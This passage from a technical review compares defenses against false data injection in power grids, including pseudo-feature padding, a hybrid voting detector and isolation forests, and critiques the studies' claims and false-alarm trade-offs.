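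Another defense changes the detector rather than the grid. In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) tried to protect neural-network detectors against intruders who adjust false readings until the network classifies them as normal. Like feature selection, their method first uses a tree-based model to rank the readings by importance. It then draws random values from the usual distributions of the least important readings and adds these values to the network's input, rather than discarding those readings. The values change each time, so the intruder cannot know exactly what input the network will receive.

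They tested the method with 1,000 adjusted attacks on each of four grids.

| Grid | Undefended network | Trained on adjusted attacks | Padded with zeros | Padded with random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 35.1% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| 30-bus | 30.4% | 58.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| 118-bus | 39.7% | 60.1% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| 300-bus | 40.0% | 64.4% | 95.0% | 96.1% |

Padding of any kind produces the large gain. Random values did better than zeros on two grids and worse on the other two, never by more than 1.1 points. Riya and colleagues prefer random values because an intruder who knew about the zeros could work around them. They didn't test that advantage, since their simulated intruder knew the network and its training data but not the padding. They left intruders who adapt to the defense for future work.

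The padding consists of invented values, so it gives the detector no new information about the grid. It also adds columns to H, the matrix that links the state to the readings. Extra columns can only enlarge the set of changes that H can explain, so a change that fitted the original matrix also fits the larger one. This contradicts Riya and colleagues' argument that the added columns break the consistency of covert attacks. The experimental gain is therefore better evidence for the method than the theory is, and it applies to attacks on a particular neural network.

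### Combining physical checks with learned detectors

A detector can also combine several sources of information. Boamah, Mittal and colleagues combined two physics-based checks with an isolation forest and a recurrent network in *Voting-Based Hybrid Framework for Robust Anomaly Detection in Smart Grid Communication Networks*, a paper for the 2026 general meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society. The physics-based checks use queueing theory to predict message delays from how fast messages arrive and how fast the equipment handles them. The detector uses four measures of network traffic, such as packet counts and round-trip times, but no voltages or power flows.

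The first check is an ordinary residual test on these measures. The second is meant to account for the part of each error that does not show up in the residual. The third is a learned detector that compresses each sample with a recurrent network, scores how poorly the network reconstructs the sample, and scores the compressed version with an isolation forest. A weighted vote combines the three results.

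Boamah and colleagues simulated 250 samples, ten of them attacked. The recall figures compare how many of those ten each method caught:

| Method | Attacked samples caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual test | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Extended residual test | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Isolation forest with recurrent network | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Weighted vote of all three | 10 of 10 | 100% |

None of the methods flagged any of the 240 normal samples. The vote caught all ten attack samples and the learned detector caught nine. The abstract describes the learned detector as improving recall "by 90%", but 90% is the recall itself. A method that misses a quarter of all attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

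The researchers also chose the weights and thresholds using labeled results, and they don't describe a separate test set. They don't report results for the isolation forest without the recurrent network, so the experiment doesn't show how much the forest contributed.

Each attack added random noise to a single measurement, typically about 8% of its value, while ordinary noise was 0.5%. Such a change normally shows up in the residual, so the attacks were not covert.

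The extended test would not help against a covert attack on meter readings. It estimates the hidden error by scaling up the visible residual according to how much of an error in that reading the state estimate would absorb. For the faulty meter in the earlier three-meter example, this gives 24.5 times the noise level, the same as the normalized residual used in the standard check. A covert attack leaves every normalized residual unchanged, so the extended test's result does not change either.

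### Where feature selection and isolation forests fit

Discarding readings before a physical check weakens the check. A loop check needs a reading from every line in the loop, and the residual test needs more readings than unknowns. On the 14-bus grid, the genetic algorithm that Sakhnini and colleagues used kept 8 of 34 readings, too few even to determine the 13 voltage angles. A control center would therefore have to run its physical checks on all the readings and apply feature selection only to the inputs of a learned detector that runs alongside them.

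An isolation forest in that role would work better with calculated inputs than with raw readings. For example, if one input were the difference between the two suburbs' loads, a few cuts could isolate the suspicious snapshot that cuts on the separate loads tend to miss. Loop errors, forecast errors and the distance from normal states could also be inputs. Calculating these inputs is feature extraction guided by knowledge of the grid. None of these 2026 experiments tested a forest with such inputs against covert attacks. Even if it worked, the forest might add little, because Hoque and colleagues and Li and colleagues already get good results from simple thresholds on such quantities.

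The forest has a clearer use against failing meters, crude falsification and odd network traffic, where anomalies really are few and different.

A layered system can also pass uncertain cases from one detector to another. On the real traffic recordings, Hoque and colleagues found that their classifier had low confidence in more than 90% of the manipulated windows it classified as normal. They propose checking the physical measurements for such windows. On a laboratory dataset, setting aside the least certain 20% of windows removed 88% of the errors. With two-minute windows, 20% would be 144 windows a day, so the second check would have to be mostly automatic.

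Each added layer also adds false alarms. Three independent tests that each flag 5% of normal snapshots would together flag about 14%. To keep the total at 5%, each test could flag only 1.7%, which lowers the best detection rate for an attack three standard deviations from normal from 91% to 81%. An isolation forest is worth that loss only if it catches attacks that the other layers miss.
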